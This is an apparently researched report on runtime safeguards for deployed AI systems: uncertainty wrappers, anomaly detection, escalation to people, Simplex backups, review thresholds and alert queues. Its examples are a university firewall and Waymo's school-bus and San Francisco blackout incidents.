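The third step uses an upper limit because a group can show no errors by chance. Suppose a group contains 200 cases and no errors. If the true error rate were p, the probability of seeing no errors would be (1 − p)^200, which falls to 1 percent when p is about 2.3 percent. The wrapper would therefore report an uncertainty of 2.3 percent, at 99 percent confidence, instead of zero.

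The wrapper then combines this figure with the scope check, as *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains. Suppose the group's limit is 2 percent and the model has a 10 percent chance of being out of scope. If the engineer cautiously assumes that every out-of-scope answer is wrong, the total uncertainty is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or 11.8 percent.

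The decision tree is the best reason to use this design with a mixed group. A network manager can read a question such as "more than twice the usual number of new devices" and say whether it makes sense and what is missing, but can't check the inside of a neural network.

In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested the design on models that identify types of white blood cell. Laboratory staff usually do this by hand, drawing boundaries on charts of how brightly the cells glow under a laser. The researchers used blood from 100 healthy donors and set aside 34 samples for testing. They based their factors on how staff read the charts, such as whether a cell lies in a crowded region and whether its neighbours have the same label.

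They measured the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. Lower scores are better, and confident wrong answers raise the score most. Giving an answer a 0.9 probability of being right adds 0.81 if it is wrong and 0.01 if it is right. For natural killer cells, the hardest type, the extra factors improved the score by 16 percent over the most basic wrapper. For B cells and T cells, which the models already identified very accurately, simple brightness readings were enough.

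Three of the samples show why a person still has to interpret an alert. In one, the wrapper reported high uncertainty, but the model was right and the hand-drawn boundary was wrong. In another, two kinds of cell overlapped so much that only a new blood sample or different chemical markers would help. In the third, the model had made a mistake, and the wrapper flagged only part of it. Jöckel and colleagues suspect that their error limits were too optimistic because cells from the same person are not independent. A firewall engineer could make the same mistake by treating a million packets from one afternoon as independent.

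The study left out the scope check because every sample came from the intended kind of donor, so it cannot show whether the wrapper would detect, say, blood from a patient with leukaemia. The landing limits that Dario and colleagues set are a better test of a scope check, and they caught fewer than a quarter of the errors.

### Risks that build slowly

Every detector so far checks one moment at a time. Under the university's table, the wrapper acts when a machine sends more than 50 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address in a night. A thief who sends 2 gigabytes a night will never trigger it but will have taken 60 gigabytes after a month. To catch the thief, the wrapper has to keep a running total for each machine and address. The security officer has to choose the period the total covers, since a longer period catches slower thieves but also includes more innocent backups.

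Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, added a short memory of earlier answers to the Fraunhofer design. They used series of ten photographs taken as a car approaches a traffic sign, with simulated rain, darkness and dirt. The model misread 7.89 percent of the signs when it used single photographs. Taking a majority vote of the answers so far cut this to 5.57 percent on average, and to 3.69 percent by the tenth photograph. The wrapper also used how far the earlier answers agreed and how certain each had been. Its Brier score improved from 0.0661 to 0.0356, and about half of the gain came from the vote. This study left out the scope check too.

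Combining evidence from successive photographs of a sign can easily create false confidence, because mud on the sign affects every photograph. When Groß and colleagues multiplied the photographs' error probabilities as if the errors were independent, the result was by far the most overconfident of any method they compared.

Their memory covers only one approach to a sign, so it is not evidence about risks that take weeks. With those risks, a detector that keeps relearning what is normal from recent network traffic may also come to classify the thief's activity as normal, if the thief starts small and increases slowly. The engineer can guard against this by also comparing current traffic with traffic from a fixed period that the network manager has checked.

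### When real cases are rare

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose the firewall makes a million decisions, 100 of which involve theft. A detector catches 99 percent of the thefts and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. It raises 99 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 102 is real. To make half the alarms real without missing more thefts, the engineer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

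Test results can hide this problem because researchers usually include plenty of errors and unfamiliar inputs. In Zoppi and colleagues' results, the model was wrong about one time in eight, and 41 percent of the withheld outputs were errors. The wrapper withheld 82 percent of the errors and about 16 percent of the correct outputs. If the model had been wrong once in 1,000 times and those rates had stayed the same, only 0.5 percent of the withheld outputs would have been errors.

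Requiring a second detector to agree helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If it is as accurate as the first, 98 true alerts and about 100 false ones would remain. In practice the detectors will share some mistakes, so the improvement will be smaller. Dario and colleagues instead rejected an image if any one of their monitors flagged it, which catches more errors but also produces more false alarms.

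Local knowledge can also narrow the search. Suppose the security officer knows that 90 of the 100 thefts will be among 10,000 night-time transfers from research servers. If the detector examines only those transfers, it raises 89 true alerts and 99 false ones. Nearly half the alerts are now true, but the wrapper misses 11 thefts instead of 1.

### Situations nobody named

All these methods work best when someone has some idea of what to look for. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, considers anomaly detection methods mature but adds that "No method can guarantee to detect all novelty". Testing also cannot show how much a detector will miss. The National Academies explain that engineers can test a novelty detector only on novelties they already have, and cannot check before launch whether future ones will be similar.

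Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses, because they can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. Some near misses are easy to overlook. A self-driving car's records may show that it stayed the required two metres from a pedestrian, but not that the pedestrian jumped out of the way. The firewall's records could mislead in the same way if a technician removes a bad block before any user complains. Dietterich says AI still needs methods for finding such cases, so for now the technician should report them.

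A wrapper can also react to a situation that nobody named if it monitors the hazard itself as well as the known causes. For example, if the count of unanswered DNS requests jumps, the wrapper could suspend the firewall's latest rules and call the network manager without knowing the cause. Such a detector fires only after the trouble has started, so it suits a lost connection, which staff can restore, much better than a fatal drug dose.

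## When should the system log more, ask a person, switch algorithm or hand over to manual work?

Every row of the university's table lists a response, but so far the group has chosen these responses largely by common sense. Before relying on any of the four responses, the group has to check what it depends on, such as whether the person on call can answer in time or whether the backup works.

### Removing the hazard first

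A response starts only after something has gone wrong, so the group should first ask whether a different design would remove the hazard. Workplace safety specialists rank controls in five levels, with the most reliable at the top. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper from MIT, similarly argues that the most effective measures eliminate hazards or make them much rarer without adding backups, for example by removing needless complexity.

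Suppose a clinic has a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and tells them how urgently they need care. The worst hazard is that it tells somebody who is having a heart attack to wait until Monday. The five levels might look like this:

| Level | Control for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Elimination | The chatbot books appointments and never judges urgency. |
| Substitution | A fixed questionnaire written by nurses replaces the free conversation. |
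| Engineering control | Code outside the model looks for any mention of chest pain and connects the patient to a nurse. |
| Administrative control | A nurse reads the day's conversations every evening. |
| Personal protection | Every reply includes the emergency number. |

The ranking fits only loosely here, especially in the last row, because it comes from factories and building sites, where personal protection means helmets and gloves. But it still shows that reading logs is a weak control, because somebody has to do it every day, and a nurse who reads about the chest pain in the evening is too late to respond.

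Developers of language models often call all such controls "guardrails". *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* (2026), a blog post from the company dxw, gives the objection that the word makes users feel safe when nobody knows how likely the control is to fail. It also gives the defence that real guardrails fail too, because people climb over balcony rails and motorway barriers rust. The objection is stronger for wrappers, because a group that writes "guardrail" in its table has not specified whether it means code that blocks an action or an instruction that the model may ignore.

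### Logging more

Extra logging suits situations that are unusual but not yet harmful, such as a campus machine contacting an unfamiliar address for the first time. The AI keeps running, and nobody has to be called in.

Recording everything is rarely practical. A connection that carries one gigabit per second would fill 10.8 terabytes of storage a day. If the firewall recorded full traffic only for the ten minutes after a trigger, each recording would take 75 gigabytes, but it would miss whatever led up to the trigger. Engineers usually solve this with a rolling buffer, which holds the last few minutes of traffic and overwrites them unless a trigger fires. The logs should go to a separate machine, because a thief who has taken over the firewall could delete them.

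Even good records do not prevent the harm they describe. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped for such buses and then drove on. Waymo explained the fault to NHTSA, America's road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software feature was meant to keep the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After an August update changed how the software predicted other road users' movements, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off.

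Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. By then the fault had led to 12 traffic citations but no collisions. The records probably helped the engineers find the fault, but they did not protect children boarding buses in the meantime. The repaired software puts staying still for the bus ahead of getting out of its way, a rule that a school bus driver could have suggested before launch.

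Logging is a reasonable response when harm builds slowly or one more case would do little damage. The group also needs to name someone to read the log and set a date for reading it. Without these, the group should treat that row of the table as having no response.

### Asking a person

Escalation works only if a person can respond in time to prevent the harm. The university has two minutes to deal with a block on DNS replies. Suppose that during office hours the alert takes 10 seconds to arrive, and the network manager takes 20 seconds to notice it, 60 to look at the traffic and 15 to decide. The total is 105 seconds, which leaves 15 to spare. At three in the morning the manager needs another four minutes to wake up and log in, so at night the wrapper should slow the traffic immediately and then call the manager. Responses can also be delayed when many requests arrive at once and have to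 queue, as happened with Waymo's cars during a San Francisco blackout.

The person also needs enough context to judge the case, and the skill and authority to decide it. An alert that reads "Block port 53? Yes/No" gives a technician very little context. It would help to show how many DNS requests are going unanswered, what the block would cut off, and what will happen if nobody replies.

Asking a person can fail even when the system has plenty of time to wait for an answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) describes one such case in Austin, Texas. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this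 a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

The car had been behaving correctly until it received the assistant's answer. The mistaken "No" sent it past children who might step into the road, whereas a mistaken "Yes" would only have made it wait a little longer. An answer that lets an AI system leave a safe state should therefore require more evidence than one that keeps it there. For instance, Waymo could require both a "No" from the assistant and a camera image in which the software no longer detects a stop arm.

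The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account leaves out what the assistant could see. A Senate investigation has raised concerns about how self-driving car companies use remote assistants, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet.

The incident also came two months after Waymo finished its software repair. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the repair. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo replies that it has had no school bus citation since March. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), the company's safety chief expresses confidence that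 its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. That may well be true, given how many other vehicles passed the bus in Austin, but it would not excuse an escalation procedure that set a correctly stopped car moving.

### Room for mistakes

The assistant's mistake might have done no harm in a more forgiving system. Dobbe lists three principles from Leveson for designing work that people share with machines:

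- Redundant paths: operators have more than one way to keep the system safe, so a single error cannot stop them.
- Incremental control: operators have enough time and feedback to act in small steps where possible.
- Error tolerance: operators can see a reversible mistake, and correct it, before it does unacceptable harm.

The Austin escalation seems to have fallen short on all three. One person's one-word answer was enough to send the car past the bus in a single step, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that anyone could have withdrawn it in time.

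The university can do better with fairly ordinary measures. For a redundant path, the engineer can give the firewall's control page a numerical address that works without DNS, and keep a cable in the server room in case the network is down. For incremental control, the manager can cut suspicious traffic by a quarter, then check how many DNS requests go unanswered before deciding whether to cut the traffic by half. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on system safety recommend such steps partly because the feedback lets operators check their assumptions. For error tolerance, each new block can expire after ten minutes unless somebody confirms it.

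Cutting traffic in steps gives a real flood longer to do damage, and a block that expires lets an attacker back in if they wait. The group may want different rules for port 53, where a mistaken block affects everyone, and for a single foreign address that nobody on campus uses.

### Switching algorithm

Switching algorithms keeps the process running when there is no time to ask a person. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for testing new controllers on dangerous equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system but is not guaranteed to be safe. A safe controller is simpler and less capable. A safety monitor tracks the state of the system and switches between the two controllers.

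The backup only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains. It does not have to do the AI's whole job. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives an extreme example, a system that stops aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a single fixed manoeuvre in which the plane rolls and then pulls up. This manoeuvre cannot get the plane to its destination, but engineers can check it far more thoroughly than they could a neural network.

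The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose a delivery robot moves towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance only twice a second, the robot may travel another metre between checks, so the switching distance must be at least 3 metres. If the monitor waited until the robot was 1 metre from the wall, the robot would crash even though the monitor had detected the danger. Real systems are much harder to calculate, and *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge in a Simplex design. Its method for cars works out every position the car could reach in the next few moments, and hands control to the backup if any of them overlaps with an obstacle.

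Some backups cannot just stop the machine. Nesti and colleagues tested their design on a pendulum that has to stay upright, so the backup had to keep balancing it. Engineers traditionally prove in advance that such a backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. The backup can then be a neural network too, with the safety of the design depending on the checks. In one case study, the method prevented collisions between F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

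Switching back to the AI is less well understood. In the traditional version of Simplex, the backup stays in control permanently (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). Nesti and colleagues let the AI return once the monitor judges it safe, but warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. If the university's wrapper switched to fixed rules whenever more than 1 percent of DNS requests went unanswered, and back to the model below 1 percent, it might switch every few seconds. The engineer can avoid this by setting two limits, for example switching to the fixed rules at 5 percent and back to the model only after the figure has stayed below 1 percent for half an hour.

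### When the backup fails too

A backup is much less useful if it fails for the same reason as the model, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose the firewall's model mishandles 1 in 100 unusual situations, and so do the fixed rules. If their failures are independent, both will fail in one of every 10,000 unusual situations. But if a tenth of the model's failures have a cause that also defeats the rules, both will fail in at least one of every 1,000 (0.1 × 0.01), which is ten times as often.

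The Ariane 5 rocket was destroyed on its first flight in 1996 after a failure of this kind. Its backup guidance computer ran the same software as the main one, and both shut down within a tenth of a second of each other when they tried to convert a number too large for the space allotted to it. The backup could have taken over if a component in the main computer had broken, but it contained the same programming mistake.

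The university could make the same error with fixed rules, even though they work very differently from a neural network. A rule that blocks any address sending ten times its usual traffic, for example, may block much of the same traffic as the model on the morning the students arrive. The rules for that week need to rely on something other than volume, such as whether each DNS reply matches a request from campus. The engineer can check this by running the rules on a replay of the traffic the model got wrong.

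The backup may also share weaknesses with the model that are easier to miss, such as reading the same faulty sensor or depending on the same power supply or DNS server. Nesti and colleagues run both controllers on a single chip and use software to keep them apart. This stops an attack on the neural network from spreading to the backup, but both would fail if the chip did. Two models from one company, such as those that ChatGPT switches between in sensitive conversations, probably share a lot of training data. A backup with different weaknesses may therefore be a better choice than a more capable one that resembles the model.

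### Returning to manual work

If no program can be trusted with the job, people have to do it themselves, and there must be enough of them. If the firewall writes 400 rules a day and a technician takes five minutes over each, doing the work manually would take about 33 hours a day. That is slightly more than four people can do in eight-hour shifts, so a university with two technicians could not keep up. The group should decide in advance which rules matter most, so that the technicians don't have to decide during the outage.

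They also need tools that work without the AI. A manual procedure is not much use if the list of network addresses is on a server that nobody can reach. Somebody should try the whole procedure with the AI switched off, because just discussing it is unlikely to uncover that problem.

An organisation can also withdraw the AI from only part of its work. In 2026, Waymo found that its software might drive into standing water on faster roads, and it tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a repair, according to NHTSA. Another NHTSA notice says Waymo also restricted freeway driving because its cars might enter closed construction zones.

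Waymo did not do the same for school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to stand down when its cars are known to be breaking traffic rules. He adds that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. A limit agreed beforehand would have made the decision depend less on Waymo's confidence in its own fixes. For example, Waymo and the school district could have agreed that two illegal passes in a month would keep the cars off bus routes during school runs.

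### Do people keep the skill?

Practised skill, the third requirement, may weaken unnoticed while the AI works well. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this among doctors at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The clinics had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it.

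In the three months before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI. That is 60 fewer patients in every 1,000, with a margin of error from 16 to 105. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and concentrated less without it.

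There are other explanations. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced. Either a heavier workload or a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for would explain this.

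Published replies to the study disagreed more about what to do than about the numbers. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. In the same exchange, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own study as a source of hypotheses and call for better trials.

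A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before the period, 26.7 percent during it and 27.2 percent after it, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI but showed no clear gain or loss afterwards. Some of them performed very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

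The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The experienced Norwegian doctors did their final examinations about four months after the AI phase on average, which gave them time to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would be less reassuring for a hospital whose system fails suddenly than for one that gives up AI permanently, since its doctors would be in much the same position as the Polish ones.

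One disputed study is weak evidence for a general loss of skill, and a recent review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence in medicine. But practice is far less disruptive than an outage that nobody can handle. The university's technicians could write firewall rules by hand for one morning a month and measure their own skill by recording how long each rule takes and how many are wrong.

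### Choosing a response

The group can choose a response for each row by asking four questions, starting with the one about time because it immediately rules out some responses.

1. How long is it until the harm occurs? If a person could not answer and act by then, software has to act alone and people can review the decision afterwards. If there are days to spare, logging may be enough.
2. Can anyone undo the action? If so, the AI can often go ahead while the wrapper keeps extra records. If not, the wrapper should hold the action until a person or a separate check has confirmed it.
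3. Is the alternative independent? A backup program, or a person who sees only what the model saw, may make the same mistake. The group should test the alternative on cases that have already fooled the model.
4. Is stopping itself dangerous? If stopping is safe, it should be what happens when nobody answers. Railway signals work this way, as the MIT OpenCourseWare notes point out, because they stay at "danger" until somebody takes action to clear them. If stopping is dangerous, the wrapper needs a way to keep going, such as slower operation, a simple backup or trained staff.

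The answers can lead to quite different responses:

| Situation | Time | Can anyone undo it? | Independent alternative | Is stopping dangerous? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campus machine contacts an unfamiliar address for the first time. | Days | Yes | The security officer, who can ask the machine's owner | No, but it would interrupt someone's work | Log more. The security officer reads the log by Friday. |
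| A hospital's model proposes an unusually high dose. | An hour | No, once the patient has taken it | A pharmacist who has the patient's notes | Yes, if the patient goes without the drug for long | Ask the pharmacist. If nobody answers in 20 minutes, call the senior doctor. |
| A landing aircraft's camera system misreads the runway in fog. | Seconds | No | Instruments that do not use the camera | Yes, because a plane cannot stop in the air | Switch to the other instruments, or climb and try again. |
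| A clinic's colonoscopy AI breaks down during the morning. | Minutes | A missed growth may go unnoticed for years | Doctors who have practised without the AI | Somewhat, because cancelling delays diagnosis | Continue manually with those doctors, and rebook the other patients. |

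## Where should thresholds be set, and how many alerts can people handle?

A pharmacist can check the occasional high dose but not every prescription, so somebody has to decide how uncertain a decision must be before the wrapper refers it to a person. In papers from 1957 and 1970 about machines that read printed characters, C. K. Chow showed that a machine should leave a character unidentified when its chance of being wrong exceeds a limit. That limit depends on how harmful a mistake is compared with leaving the character unidentified. A wrapper can use the same rule with an extra term for mistakes made by the people who review the difficult cases.

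### When a review is worth its cost

The rule needs four numbers:

- p is the chance that the model's decision is wrong.
- E is the cost of a wrong decision.
- R is the cost of a review.
- h is the chance that the decision is wrong after a person has reviewed it.

If the model acts alone, the expected cost is p × E. If a person reviews the decision, it is R + h × E. The review is worth its cost when p × E > R + h × E, and dividing both sides by E gives the threshold:

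p > R/E + h

Suppose a technician's review of a blocking rule costs £10, a wrong decision costs £2,000 in lost work, and technicians get wrong 1 percent of the cases they review. The wrapper should escalate when the chance of an error without review is above 10/2,000 + 0.01, or 1.5 percent. At exactly 1.5 percent, escalating and not escalating both have an expected cost of £30.

The reviewer's error rate can easily matter more than the cost of the review. When the engineer and the network manager disagreed about the chance of a wrong block, a call was worth making if that chance was above 1 in 1,000, but this calculation assumed that the manager always decides correctly. If the manager is wrong 1 percent of the time, the threshold rises from 0.1 percent to 1.1 percent. The engineer's estimate of 1 in 200 is then below the threshold and the manager's estimate of 1 in 10 is above it, so they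 now have to settle their disagreement.

The threshold falls only slightly when errors cost more. If a wrong decision cost £2 million instead of £2,000, the threshold would fall from 1.5 percent to just over 1 percent, because below that the reviewer is more likely to be wrong than the model. When a mistake could cost that much, the group needs a better reviewer or a second independent check, because lowering the threshold further will not help.

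The threshold also depends on which kind of mistakes reviewers make. The number h includes cases where the reviewer overruled the model when it was right, as the remote assistant did with the Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus in Austin. If reviewers never overrule a right decision and miss only 1 percent of the wrong ones, a review costs R + 0.01 × p × E, and the threshold drops to about 0.5 percent. The engineer can measure both kinds of mistake by mixing old cases with known answers into the reviewers' work. These cases should be difficult, like the ones the wrapper will send.

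Domain experts supply the cost of an error, which can vary enormously between actions. A wrong block on port 53 might cost £100,000, which gives a review threshold of 1.01 percent. A wrong block on a rarely used foreign address might cost £20, which gives a threshold of 50 percent. A single threshold for the whole firewall would be badly wrong for at least one of these actions. The experts also know how long a review takes and what harm the delay does. The engineer supplies p, usually from the model's confidence score.

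If that score is poorly calibrated, the rule gives the wrong answer even when the costs are right. Suppose the model estimates a 1 percent chance of error for each of 10,000 decisions, so the wrapper lets them all through, but 4 percent are wrong. At the original costs, the 400 errors cost £800,000, whereas reviewing every decision would have cost £300,000, including the cost of the reviewers' own mistakes. Overestimating the chance of error also wastes money. If the model estimates 3 percent when the true rate is 0.5 percent, the wrapper sends all 10,000 decisions for review, which costs £300,000 instead of £100,000 and doubles the number of errors from 50 to 100.

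### How many decisions must experts check first?

Before launch, the group can test a threshold by asking experts to judge a sample of the decisions that the wrapper would have let through. A small sample is enough if the model makes almost no mistakes. Under the formula that the Fraunhofer wrapper uses for error-free samples, 45 correct decisions in a row give 90 percent confidence that the error rate is below 5 percent. A single mistake among the 45 would mean that this result no longer holds.

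Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, worked out that the number of evaluations a team needs grows with the inverse square of the margin between the model's true error rate and the highest rate the organisation will accept. Halving the margin therefore roughly quadruples the number of evaluations. In a simulation with a limit of 10 percent, 600 evaluations were enough when the true error rate was 5 percent, but the team would have needed 16,300 when it was 9 percent.

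Cho and Sun also proved that no method of choosing which decisions to check can avoid this growth in every case. Running the AI more often shows how many answers pass an automatic check, but not how many of them an expert would accept.

Cho and Sun tested their method on 8,495 questions about company financial reports. One language model answered each question, and a stronger one scored the answer from 0 to 1 and suggested corrections, for up to ten rounds. The share of right answers rose from about 54 percent in the first round to 89 percent in the last. That still left 11 percent wrong, so releasing every answer would have exceeded their 5 percent error limit.

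Cho and Sun tested rules that release an answer once the checking model has given several high scores in a row. Requiring five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 let the system handle 77 percent of the questions without a person, but 5.7 percent of the released answers were wrong. Requiring three perfect scores in a row kept errors within the limit but released only 1.3 percent of the answers.

Their own method tests several combinations of score and number of rounds against the experts' marks, and uses a combination only if there is good evidence that it meets the limit. Otherwise, every question goes to a person. With 1,000 evaluations, every question went to a person in 27 of 30 trials, and the system handled an average of 2.5 percent of questions. With 5,000 evaluations, it handled 24 percent, and about 1.2 percent of the released answers were wrong.

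If each evaluation takes two minutes, 5,000 of them take 167 hours, or about a month of one person's work. If every released answer then saves one review, the team recovers that time after about 20,700 questions. This is practical for a bank that answers thousands of such questions a week, but much less so for a hospital ward. In a smaller test on 1,676 harder questions, 800 evaluations were not enough to approve the best combination under the 5 percent limit, even though only about 1.5 percent of the answers it released had errors.

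The guarantee covers only questions like those in the trial, and only while both models stay the same. An operator could help to check these conditions. The "expert evaluations" in the financial study came from the benchmark's answer key and an improved grading program, with some checking against the original reports. Real experts are less consistent, as the disagreements among OpenAI's clinicians showed.

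A limit on the average error rate can also let through decisions that should go to a person. If 90 decisions each have a 0.5 percent chance of error and 10 each have a 10 percent chance, the average is 1.45 percent. That is below the 1.5 percent threshold for reviewing a single blocking rule, although the wrapper should clearly escalate the 10 risky decisions. The group can reduce this problem by setting a separate limit for each kind of action.

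### When the queue grows

Even a well-chosen threshold can send people more cases than they can handle. Ten reviewers who take two minutes per case can clear 300 an hour. If 120 cases arrive in a normal hour, the reviewers are busy 40 percent of the time, and the team may seem too big. If the cases are independent, the hourly number will rarely fall outside the range of about 90 to 150. Months of records might not include a single hour with 200 cases, let alone the 300 that the team can clear.

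Now suppose one event, such as a power cut, affects many cases at once and raises the number to 600 an hour. The backlog grows by 300 every hour. After two hours, 600 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait two hours for an answer. If requests then return to 120 an hour, the team can clear only 180 cases an hour from the backlog and needs another three hours and 20 minutes to catch up.

A team can also fall behind without any such event if it has too little spare capacity. For example, one reviewer might clear 30 cases an hour on average, with cases arriving at random and some taking much longer than others. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from request to answer is 1/(30 − arrivals per hour) hours. That is four minutes at 15 cases an hour, 20 minutes at 27 and a full hour at 29. A staffing plan that keeps reviewers busy almost all the time may therefore be far too slow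 for responses needed within two minutes.

A longer queue also raises the threshold, because the cost of a review includes the harm done while people wait. If a long wait raises that cost from £10 to £100, the threshold for the blocking rule rises from 1.5 to 6 percent, and the wrapper should let more decisions through. This is risky because the event that filled the queue may be new to the model, whose confidence scores may then be wrong just when the wrapper relies on them more. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue that rare situations in which many things go wrong together can account for most of what failures cost society.

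### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. Sometimes, however, a car first sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that this was the safest choice.

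Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, explains that the company introduced these confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller outages, but this time Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers at intersections and in traffic lanes.

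SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to California's utilities regulator on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes what happened to the people trying to get past them. Together with Waymo's account of its own requests, it gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation. A Waymo car is blocking traffic, and they have to move it to make room for other crews. |
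| About 3 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to Waymo's remote assistants rise well above the usual level. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for an address near 7th Street. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way. |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first ask Waymo to move the car. |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call about another Waymo car, which is blocking a crew on its way to a fire. |
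| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about that car. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. City staff call again about the ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of trouble with driverless cars reach their peak. |

City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening, for two hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly. The same power cut had raised the number of emergency calls by about 40 percent, so the dispatchers had little time to spare. SFMTA adds that there had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls during another emergency without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after a text from the mayor.

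Accounts of the scale differ. Waymo told the regulator that 829 of its cars were in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably confuses stops with cars. Waymo noted in its filing that some of the stops may have had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. After 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, which fits SFCTA's count of at least 63 manual retrievals. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city recorded at least four.

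### Why the answers came too late

Philip Koopman, the self-driving safety specialist who questioned Waymo's response to the school bus violations, told Fortune the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started.

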